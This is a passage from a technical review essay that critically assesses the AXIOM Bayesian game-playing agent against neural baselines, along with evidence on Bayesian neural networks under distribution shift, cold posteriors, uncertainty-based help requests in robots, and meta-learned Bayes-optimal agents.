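| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | **189** ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | **−55** ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | **−55** ± 17 |

AXIOM had the best mean in six games, tied with the better rival in two, and was behind both rivals in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that its average was "higher, or on par" in every game, which is inconsistent with the results in their table. In Drive, AXIOM trailed BBF by three times AXIOM's standard deviation. Its lead over DreamerV3 in Impact is small compared with the variation between runs.

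AXIOM's leads in Gold and Hunt are much too large to be due to chance. To check that the neural agents could learn these games, Heins and colleagues ran them for 100,000 steps. On Hunt, BBF eventually matched the level AXIOM reached after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 stayed near random play. On Gold, both neural agents improved but remained below AXIOM. This is strong evidence that AXIOM was far more data-efficient on these two games.

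AXIOM did not master every game. The description of Aviate lists only one reward, a penalty for crashing, so AXIOM's score of −90 means it crashed about every 110 steps, or every eight seconds at human playing speed.

The setup may also have favoured AXIOM. It received the full images, while BBF and DreamerV3 received shrunken versions with about a fifth and a quarter as many pixels, respectively. Heins and colleagues took these sizes, and most of the two models' other settings, from published work. They did not tune either model for a 10,000-step test. Rainbow's results against SimPLe showed how much such tuning can matter.

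AXIOM's model is much smaller than its rivals' networks, but its planner is slow:

| Agent | Parameters | Model update per step | Planning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 million | 18 ms | 252–534 ms |
| BBF | 6.47 million | 135 ms | none |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms |

AXIOM plans with 64 to 512 candidate sequences. With the 512 used in the main experiments, it takes about 550 milliseconds per step, four times as long as BBF and half as long as DreamerV3. At that rate, 10,000 steps take about 92 minutes, although the paper gives a training time of about 30 minutes. Using fewer sequences did not significantly change the scores, so AXIOM could run in about half the time, but BBF would still be faster.

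### Removing parts of AXIOM

Heins and colleagues also tested three altered versions of AXIOM. One never merged components, and another planned only for reward. In the third, they set by hand the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting AXIOM learn how distance matters.

| Game | AXIOM | No merging | No information gain | Hand-set distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −71 | −76 |
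| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −7 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −32 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 190 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 200 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | 207 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 216 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 181 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −43 | −38 |

Merging matters most in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen. Without it, AXIOM has to learn separately what happens at each location. Merging accounts for about 70% of AXIOM's lead over the better rival in Gold and about 80% in Hunt. Even without merging, AXIOM beat both rivals in these games, so the rest of its design also helped.

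Removing information gain raised the mean score in eight of the ten games. Most of these increases are small compared with the variation between seeds, but those in Drive and Cross are large.

The version without information gain scored higher in Cross, but that result is misleading. After a few collisions, it stopped trying to cross the road, so it lost few points. A player that never left the starting position would presumably score 0 and beat all the agents tested. The greedy robot with a pessimistic prior gave up on its new grip in much the same way.

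With information gain, AXIOM kept trying, but it also sought out collisions. Hitting a car is informative early in learning, so the planner gives it some value. This complicates the claim that Bayesian agents are safer. A collision in the game loses one point, but a robot that explored this way could injure someone unless a separate constraint prevented it.

Merging made this worse in Cross. Once AXIOM had merged all its experiences of moving up without a collision into one familiar component, it expected to learn little from moving up, but still expected to learn from hitting a new kind of car. Without merging, each location kept its own component, so the agent still expected to learn from visiting the rarely reached top of the road, and it got across more often. Heins and colleagues conclude that merging too early can hurt learning, and leave the best timing as an open question. They also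 expect information gain to be more useful in games where rewards are harder to find. That is plausible, since random exploration failed badly on Deep Sea, but these ten games don't test it.

The hand-set distance raised the score in nine games and lowered it by one point in Gold. With it, AXIOM beat both rivals in all ten. Heins and colleagues present this as an example of how easily a designer can add knowledge to a Bayesian model, but they acknowledge that the distance needs tuning for each game. Any play used for that tuning should count towards the agent's data. Their appendix lists two groups of games separately but gives the same distance, 1.25, for both, which is probably a misprint.

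No experiment tested a version of AXIOM with the same assumptions about objects but a single best guess in place of each posterior. The version without information gain comes closest, because its planner ignores how much AXIOM still has to learn. It usually scored higher than the full version, so AXIOM's lead over the neural agents does not come from using uncertainty to explore. Merging is a better candidate for a Bayesian advantage, because it uses a Bayesian comparison of a simpler and a more complex model. A simpler rule for merging similar clusters might work as well, but Heins and colleagues did not try one.

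### Changing colours and shapes

To test robustness, Heins and colleagues changed the games' appearance after 5,000 steps. In one test they recoloured all the objects and the background, and in another they replaced squares with circles and triangles.

AXIOM performed well when objects changed shape, because the identity mixture still matched them to their old types. New colours often lowered its score briefly, because it treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved.

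The neural agents did at least as well. DreamerV3 also coped with new shapes, and sometimes lost points after a colour change before recovering. Neither change affected BBF. Heins and colleagues suggest that BBF had not learned enough by step 5,000 for the changes to lower its score much. This is convincing for games like Gold, where it had learned almost nothing. A fairer test would change the colours only after every agent had learned the game. The experiment does not support the claim that Bayesian agents generalise better. All three agents also kept learning after the change, so the experiment measured adaptation more than performance under new conditions.

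### What a person can read from the model

AXIOM's world model is much easier to read than a neural network's weights. Its variables stand for things like position and colour, so Heins and colleagues can draw the future it predicts as coloured shapes. They can also plot where it predicts rewards and penalties. In Impact, the components that predict a penalty lie along the bottom of the screen, where the player loses the ball.

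Heins and colleagues used this readability to fix the problem with colours. When the colours changed, they set the identity mixture to recognise objects by shape alone. In Explode, where the player, bomber and bombs have different shapes, AXIOM then kept its old types and its score did not drop. The fix made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, because useful and harmful objects in those games share a shape. This is better evidence of interpretability than a plot, because they understood the model well enough to edit it and to explain where the edit failed.

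AXIOM's choices are harder to follow than its model. For each action, it simulates 512 sequences of 32 steps three times, or about 49,000 predicted steps. A person can look at the plan it chose but could not do the simulation by hand, so AXIOM does poorly on simulatability. Heins and colleagues did not test whether people could predict its actions.

Bayesian inference also does little to make the readable parts of AXIOM readable. Those parts are easy to understand because the designers chose position, colour and size as the model's variables. A version that used single best guesses instead of probability distributions would be just as readable.

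### Games that match the priors

The ten games form a benchmark called Gameworld 10k, which the same team created. Its rules, as VERSES describes them, match AXIOM's assumptions closely:

| AXIOM's assumption | Rule in Gameworld |
|---|---|
| An object is a patch of similar colour | Objects are single-colour shapes |
| Objects move in linear pieces | Objects move in linear pieces |
| Only the nearest other object matters | At most one interaction happens per frame, at short range |
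| The current situation predicts the reward | Rewards arrive in the same step as the event that caused them |

VERSES acknowledges that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment". Heins and colleagues likewise list their engineered priors as a limitation, and hope that future agents will discover such priors from data.

VERSES says it avoided Atari games, the usual benchmark for agents like BBF, because they have quirks irrelevant to its research question. In Pong the ball sometimes disappears, and in Kaboom the penalty for missing bombs arrives much later. Avoiding such quirks is a fair reason to build a cleaner test, and Gameworld also lets researchers change colours or physics during a game. But hidden objects and delayed rewards are common outside arcade games, and an agent that plans 32 steps ahead would struggle with a reward that comes later than that.

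The test did not meet Chollet's condition that agents have similar prior knowledge, because AXIOM started with knowledge about objects that BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from pixels. A neural agent with the same knowledge would provide a more informative comparison. Heins and colleagues mention several neural agents that model objects, including OC-STORM, which gets its objects from a pre-trained vision network, but they did not run any of them on Gameworld. Their results show that good assumptions about objects can save a great deal of data, but not whether a Bayesian agent uses those assumptions better than a neural network would.

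### Reruns and extensions

The consultancy Soothsayer Analytics reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses’ AXIOM*, call this an independent validation, but VERSES published the document, which lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. The rerun left out BBF, which had beaten AXIOM in Drive by a wider margin than DreamerV3 had.

DreamerV3 again scored higher than AXIOM in Cross and Drive, and this time also in Impact, with 204 points to AXIOM's 188. AXIOM was again clearly ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It took 305 to 857 milliseconds per step, while DreamerV3 took 975 to 1,414.

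AXIOM's mean scores in the rerun were within five points of the originals in every game, and in Bounce, Explode and Gold both the means and the standard deviations were identical. Fresh random seeds would normally produce larger differences. In Explode, for example, the means of two independent sets of ten runs would typically differ by around 10 points. The consultants therefore probably used the original seeds. If so, the rerun confirms that the code produces the published numbers but adds little evidence about how reliably AXIOM learns.

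Deshpande and colleagues also measured how many steps each agent needed to reach AXIOM's final level of reward. The measure is unreliable. DreamerV3's mean score in Gold was −18, yet three of its ten runs reached the target after an average of 27 steps, apparently by collecting a few lucky coins at the start.

Extensions have not yet shown that AXIOM works on harder games. VERSES describes a version with two levels of slots, which first finds single-colour parts and then groups them into whole objects. In its example, this version separates the objects in a more detailed Explode, but VERSES reports no game score. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites AXIOM as evidence that agents can plan from pixels with structured models, but calls the games "simplified".

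### Other agents with explicit models

Before AXIOM, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) introduced EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which also learns games with an explicit Bayesian model. EMPA infers a game's causal rules by Bayesian inference and chooses actions to reveal them. Its prior includes objects and physics, as AXIOM's does, but also agents and goals, ideas that psychologists trace back to infancy.

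Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people learning the same games. Many of those games require difficult exploration and long-range planning, which Heins and colleagues deliberately left out of Gameworld. They designed its games so that a person could solve them within minutes. However, they give no human scores, so their results show how AXIOM compares with two neural networks but not how close it comes to human learning.

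Active inference has also worked outside games. In *Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference*, Casamayor Pujol, Sedlak and colleagues (2025) used it to manage a chain of computing services spread over several devices. Each agent adjusts one service to meet targets such as a maximum response time. Tommaso Salvatori and Karl Friston worked on both this project and AXIOM.

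The agents met over 90% of the targets when they started with tested models of how their actions would affect the services, and about 80% when they had to learn those models while running. The difference of about ten percentage points is a rough measure of how much the supplied models helped. A reinforcement learning method achieved similar results but needed extensive training first. The agents could work well from the start largely because they already had a model. They could also directly observe everything they needed, which is a considerable advantage over an agent that starts from pixels.

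Neural world models have also become more data-efficient. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested an agent with such a model on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that requires exploration and long-term reasoning. After one million steps, the agent scored 67.42%, compared with 65.0% for humans and 53.2% for DreamerV3. Its world model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The agent trains its policy on both real and imagined experience, and it represents images as patches that it matches to patches it has already seen.

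A million steps is 100 times AXIOM's budget, so this result does not show that the transformer would learn Gameworld as quickly as AXIOM. But Craftax-classic is a much harder game, and Dedieu and colleagues reached human level on it without giving their agent a model of objects. They also published three months before AXIOM appeared, so Heins and colleagues could have compared AXIOM with a stronger neural world model than DreamerV3.

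## Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar data

The AXIOM results could not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. Image classification allows a cleaner test because researchers can use the same neural network and dataset to compare predictions from a single set of trained weights with predictions averaged over a posterior on the weights.

Zhou and colleagues expect Bayesian neural networks to handle large datasets and many input dimensions better than Gaussian processes do. They also claim better generalisation for Bayesian inference as a whole, although their table leaves the generalisation cell for Bayesian neural networks empty. The most thorough experiments count against the broad claim, because averaging over an accurate posterior improved predictions on familiar kinds of images, but the gain disappeared when the images changed.

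### Averaging over a posterior

Ordinary training searches for one good set of weights, w. If the training penalises large weights, the result is roughly the most probable set under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. A Bayesian neural network instead uses every set of weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

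In this posterior predictive integral, x is a new input, y is a possible label and D is the training data. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by sampling some sets of weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions. The average can be suitably cautious even when the individual networks are overconfident. If half of the sampled networks are certain that an image shows a cat and half are certain that it shows a dog, the average gives each animal a probability of 50%.

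*Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2021 introduction to the subject, divides the approximations into those that sample and those that optimise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most accurate sampling method in common use. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates it sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. After many small steps, an accept-or-reject rule corrects for errors in the simulation. Given enough time, the positions are samples from the true posterior. Other samplers reduce computation by estimating the slope from small batches of data and skipping the correction.

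The other common approximations are variational inference, dropout and deep ensembles. Variational inference usually covers only the area around one good solution. The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights. Each trained network is approximately a MAP solution, so many researchers don't consider ensembles Bayesian.

### Sampling at full cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of a practical design to find out how a nearly exact posterior behaves. They used 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all the training images. The whole run used as much computation as over 60 million passes of ordinary training, which typically needs a few hundred. They did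 not propose this as a practical method.

They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
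| Cheap sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On ordinary images, HMC beat the single network by 6.2 percentage points. The ensemble beat the same network by 5.1 points, so most of the gain did not require an accurate posterior. On corrupted images, HMC did clearly worse than the three approximations that need less compute. It did no better than the single network, and did worse when the images were heavily corrupted.

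HMC was somewhat better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar photographs of house numbers and used each method's confidence to tell them apart. The probability that a method was more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one was 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for the ensemble, but a specialised detection method with no posterior on the weights scored 0.99.

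The form of the prior on the weights made little difference. On a film-review classification task, three priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more, because it largely determines which functions the network can easily represent. In both Bayesian and ordinary networks, the designer supplies this prior knowledge by choosing the architecture.

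The comparison also left out another kind of built-in knowledge, data augmentation. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 usually includes flipped and shifted copies of the images, which still show the same objects. Izmailov and colleagues omitted these copies for every method because they are not independent observations and so don't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar single network reached 92.2% with augmentation and somewhat more training images. This simple knowledge about photographs apparently helped more than Bayesian inference did, even with 60 million passes.

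### Dead pixels

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, explains why the accurate posterior did so badly. It covers cases in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single network, although a person could still recognise the images.

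The simplest example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight on a corner pixel has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood is the same whatever that weight's value, and by Bayes' rule its posterior is identical to its prior. HMC therefore gives the weight a new random value in every sample, while MAP training sets it to zero, the most probable value under the prior.

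The random weights on the corner pixels do no harm until those pixels brighten. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior that gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Under that prior, raising 100 of these pixels by one unit shifts the input to a first-layer neuron by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. This change does not affect the MAP network.

Averaging over many samples does not cancel these shifts, because the neurons are not linear. A common type of neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input was 0 before the corners brightened, its average output rises from 0 to about 0.4. In a model that is linear in its weights, the shifts would cancel. Gaussian process regression avoids this problem for a similar reason, so this result is not evidence against PILCO.

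The same problem affects any combination of inputs that stayed constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same value, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. When noise makes the two pixels differ, the network's predictions depend on that undetermined difference. Networks that scan an image in small patches have the same problem if the pixels within every patch are related in this way. This explains why noise did so much damage, while rotating or stretching the digits, which mostly preserves such relationships, did little.

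Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise barely affected the MAP network's accuracy but lowered the Bayesian network's. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, both networks performed about equally well.

Bayesian networks also failed on changes other than noise. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian version of one architecture was nearly 20 percentage points behind both the ensemble and the single network. With the same architecture, a Bayesian network did beat a single network when ten pixels revealed the label in training but not in the test. It scored 64%, compared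 with 49% for the single network and 73% for an ensemble.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good account of uncertainty should not collapse when an image is only slightly unusual. They are replying to a possible defence of the Bayesian network, that it should be unsure about strange images and that accuracy is the wrong measure. They also found that under heavy corruption, the Bayesian network's probabilities were much worse than the ensemble's, and for pixelated images they were worse than the single network's.

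Too few training examples cause the same problem because they leave many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53% and the MAP network 66%. With 1,000, both scored 90%. This counts against Zhou and colleagues' rating of Bayesian neural networks as "good" for data efficiency, though other evidence is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues found that with small training sets, the Bayesian network gave better probabilities than the single network on CIFAR-10 but worse ones on film reviews.

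Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is close to a MAP solution and so ignores the dead pixels. Dropout and variational inference also performed well, so the less exact methods were the better choice for corrupted images.

Izmailov and colleagues improved the results considerably by designing a prior that keeps weights close to zero along directions in which the training inputs hardly varied. The Bayesian network then became competitive with ensembles on most corruptions, although it still did worse than the single network when the contrast changed. As with deep Gaussian processes on half-cheetah, the improvement came from changing the prior, not the inference method.

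### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt a year earlier, which was that the standard posterior might predict poorly even on familiar data. They changed its "temperature" T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. At lower temperatures, it counts each observation 1/T times and sharpens the prior to match. For the robot that succeeded in three grasps, three successes count as thirty at T = 0.1. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate rises from 0.80 to 31/32, or about 0.97, without any new evidence.

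If the model and prior were right, overcounting the data like this should make predictions worse on average. But on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues got much better predictions at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1, where the Bayesian network did worse than a single trained network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The team called this pattern the cold posterior effect, and noted that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, sometimes by accident.

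They looked for the cause in the inference, the prior and the likelihood. Their diagnostics suggested that the sampler was accurate, and it agreed with HMC on small artificial problems. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn at random from it assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which is implausible for photographs. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect.

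Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared on CIFAR-10. Flipped and shifted copies give the network more evidence than the formula accounts for, and a lower temperature partly corrects for this. Augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, which weren't augmented. Using HMC, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best on the reviews, but their prior was much narrower than Wenzel and colleagues', so the two results are hard to compare.

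Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer another explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. The usual model allows for many wrong labels, but people have checked the labels in datasets like CIFAR-10 carefully, and labelling the same image again would add little information. Lowering the temperature treats the labels as more reliable. On this view, the standard posterior is misspecified, and the cold one is closer to what the researchers believe.

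Lower temperatures do not solve the problem of unfamiliar data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that lowering the temperature improved performance on noisy data but worsened it on some other corruptions, with no significant improvement on average.

### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used small networks, and sampling has become much faster since. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it, down from 10 to 100 times as long. They call the cold posterior effect a misconception and attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood.

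Results from several recent papers support the use of sampling in Bayesian neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a sampler reached 91% accuracy with a network of 11 million weights, compared with 90% for an ensemble. On another image task, with a network of 22 million weights, the sampler matched the ensemble's accuracy and gave better probabilities. Researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, by sampling 218 million of them. The sampled model was better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one at detecting unfamiliar text, scoring 0.95 against 0.80, but slightly worse at predicting English.

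This is good evidence that sampling has become practical for medium-sized networks. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, because the image results Sommer and Rügamer list come from familiar data, and detecting unfamiliar text doesn't show that a network handles it correctly. They also acknowledge that current uses typically involve only millions of weights. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls near-exact inference impractical for most real tasks and recommends dropout and ensembles instead.

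Ensembles still do better in recent tests under changed conditions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn to imitate Bayesian predictions without a posterior over their own weights. Averaging an ensemble of these networks improved the predicted probabilities by 1.7–3.1% within their training range and by 1.8–2.7% beyond it. A variational posterior improved them by 0.2–2.5% within that range but gave no improvement beyond it, regardless of the number of samples. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine methods for scoring sleep recordings, says it is unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes networks more reliable when the data change.

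It is also unclear how much an ensemble's disagreement reveals in very large models. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, cites evidence that ensemble members become more alike as networks grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty into a part that ensembles can detect and a part they miss, and finds that the detected share increases as language models grow. Both can be true if the members disagree less but the uncertainty they miss shrinks even faster.

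Uncertainty about weights also leaves out much of the missing information a language model needs, such as what a user meant by a vague request. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues for a broader Bayesian treatment, in which the system uses its uncertainty to decide what to learn next instead of just declining to answer.

### A robot that asks for help

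An agent that predicts poorly on unfamiliar data can still benefit from a good measure of uncertainty, because it can stop and ask for help when it is unsure. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot controller that does this. The controller learns by imitating demonstrations, then has to work on machines whose weights or lengths have changed, without being told about the change.

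The controller's input is a short history of states, actions and rewards, from which a network can infer, for example, that a pendulum has become heavier. Variational inference gives each of the network's weights its own mean and standard deviation. At each step, the controller samples several sets of weights, applies the average of the actions they recommend, and uses the spread of those actions as its uncertainty. It averages this spread over the last few steps and compares it with

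threshold = c × Ω

where Ω is the average uncertainty on the machines it has already trained on, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the controller stops, requests demonstrations on the current machine, retrains on all its data and starts again.

Thakur and colleagues varied the weight of the pole on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm. Runs with higher uncertainty earned less reward, so the uncertainty helped predict failure. They tested the requests for help on two simulated walking and swimming robots, using trained neural controllers in place of human teachers. When the machines came in random order, the controller made fewer requests than one that requested demonstrations on every machine, and performed nearly as well.

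In another test, the first two machines were similar and the third was different. After two requests, the controller did better across all the machines than the one that always made a request, because it had skipped the second machine and used its second request on the third. Thakur and colleagues chose this order on purpose, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how many requests it would usually save.

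Their comparison also does not show how much Bayesian inference itself helped. They tested the Bayesian network against a controller that always asked, one that never asked, and Gaussian processes, which did much worse when the input had many dimensions. An ensemble, or a simple measure of how far the current input lay from the training data, might have worked just as well.

### Uncertainty in today's robot policies

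Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested something close to that simple measure. They worked with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model like π*0.6, and left its weights unchanged. They gave the network's internal features, z, for each new situation to a Gaussian process, and used only its variance:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

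Z contains the features of the training demonstrations, k measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, K contains the similarities among the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is near 0 for inputs close to the demonstrations and near 1 for inputs far from them. With one stored observation and a similarity of 0.5 to it, the score is about 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

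On simulated household tasks, this score worked about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained policies for ranking tasks by failure rate, choosing which new demonstrations to collect, and deciding when to hand over to a stronger policy. It was also up to 50 times faster to compute. Such disagreement was a strong baseline, since in earlier work by Römer and colleagues, a method that used it needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

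Keller and colleagues could also score the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state separately, to show which was unfamiliar. This makes the system modestly more interpretable than a single uncertainty figure would. The robot's actions still come from an ordinary neural policy, and the Bayesian part only determines when the robot asks for help.

However, an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. Keller and colleagues found that the standard tests mainly measure how well a score distinguishes tasks covered by the demonstrations from those that are not, and only weakly measure how well it identifies difficult situations within a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also warns that a change in a modern policy's inputs does not by itself reliably predict failure.

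*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that a failing robot's uncertainty may be low for most of a run, with only brief spikes just before the failure. Averaging over the whole run hides those spikes, so the paper's method takes the highest value within short windows, which predicted failures much better than averaging did. The method computes uncertainty from the policy's own action probabilities, without a posterior over the weights.

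Designers can also predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a robot policy's internal features, uses several uncertainty measures from language models as baselines, and reports promising results. Such a detector must learn from examples of failure, whereas Keller and colleagues' score needs only the demonstrations used to train the policy.

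## Neural networks trained to act like Bayesian agents

The Bayesian networks in the last section had a probability distribution over their weights. An ordinary network with a single set of weights can also learn to act like a Bayesian agent if it has a memory and is trained on many different tasks. Nobody gives it an explicit prior or programs it to apply Bayes' rule. The network is a black box, yet in the simple cases that researchers can check, it behaves almost exactly as Bayesian theory prescribes. This is the most serious problem for the contrast that Zhou and colleagues draw between Bayesian inference and black-box networks.

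Neural networks can be trained to act like Bayesian agents through memory-based meta-learning. During training, an optimiser slowly changes the network's weights over a huge number of tasks. In use, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only through its memory of what has happened so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this leads to Bayesian behaviour.

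### The training tasks act as a prior

Suppose designers want a network to predict whether a robot's next grasp will succeed. They create many simulated mugs, each with its own success rate θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each mug, the network receives the outcomes so far, but not θ, and outputs a probability q that the next grasp will succeed. Its log loss is −log q if the grasp succeeds and −log(1 − q) if it fails, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. Training reduces the average loss over all the mugs.

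The best answer after three successes follows from counting. A mug with success rate θ gives three successes in a row with probability θ³ and four with probability θ⁴. Averaged over the uniform distribution, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/5. Of 100,000 simulated mugs, about 25,000 therefore begin with three successes, and about 20,000 of those succeed again. The network can't tell the 25,000 mugs apart, so it has to give the same answer for all of them. Its average loss is

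−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The average log loss is lowest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8, the same estimate the Bayesian agent with a uniform prior reached. The average loss is 0.722 bits for an answer of 0.8 and 0.786 bits for an answer of 0.9. It is infinite for the raw frequency of 1.0, because some of the grasps fail.

The general result concerns the posterior predictive, which here averages over hypotheses about the task instead of over network weights:

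P(x | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

Here h is the history so far and x is the next observation. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compare it with any other predictor Q:

E[loss of Q] = E[loss of P] + E[D(P ‖ Q)]

D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ P(x | h) log(P(x | h)/Q(x | h)). It is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so only the posterior predictive achieves the lowest expected loss. In the grasping example, the divergence for an answer of 0.9 is the extra 0.064 bits. The equation holds because, among training sequences that begin with h, the next observation has the distribution P(x | h). Ortega and colleagues therefore call the training data "Bayes-filtered".

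The mix of training tasks therefore acts as the prior. If the designers had drawn the success rates from the pessimistic Beta(2, 8) distribution, the best answer after three successes would have been 0.385. But under that distribution, only about 12 mugs in 100,000 would succeed on their first ten attempts. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for such a mug (0.6), but the network would have been trained on very few such histories and would have to extrapolate from others.

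The argument assumes that the training distribution can produce the real task, that the network is large enough to represent the best predictor, and that training finds that predictor. Ortega and colleagues call this last assumption "very strong".

To train an agent that acts, designers replace the log loss with the total reward over an episode. The policy that earns the most on average is then Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, including in how it explores. With this training, the robot that never stopped to read a map under posterior sampling could learn to read it, if doing so raised its total reward. It would also need no planning in use, because that computation happens during training. But this policy is much harder to learn than a predictor, because nobody knows the optimal actions beforehand and the agent's own choices determine what data it sees.

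### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for the exact Bayesian solution to be known. They trained ten recurrent networks per task, with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next value in a random sequence, such as a series of coin tosses. The other four were bandit tasks, in which the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown average rewards.

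The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. On the prediction tasks, the two gave nearly the same probabilities at each step, and on the bandit tasks they earned nearly the same reward. The match also held in 30-step episodes, though the networks had trained on 20-step ones. All the training runs ended close to the Bayes-optimal solution, although they differed early on.

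Mikulik and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of agent store. To predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, a Bayesian agent needs to store only the number of heads and tails. The researchers gave both agents the same inputs and trained an additional network to translate one agent's internal states into the other's. They checked whether a translated state led to the same output as the original.

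Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the network stores more information than the task requires. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may put a recurrent network in different states.

This is good evidence that the networks track the same information as a Bayesian agent, though how well their states translate is a weak measure by itself. On the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated fairly well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. After training, the translated states also produced the right outputs, which is stronger evidence.

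The networks needed 10 million training steps for the prediction tasks and 100 million for the bandits. A Bayesian agent with the right prior needs no training on these tasks, and for the coin it can store its whole belief as two counts. Meta-learning is more useful where nobody can write down or compute the exact solution, but then nobody can check how close the network has come to it either.

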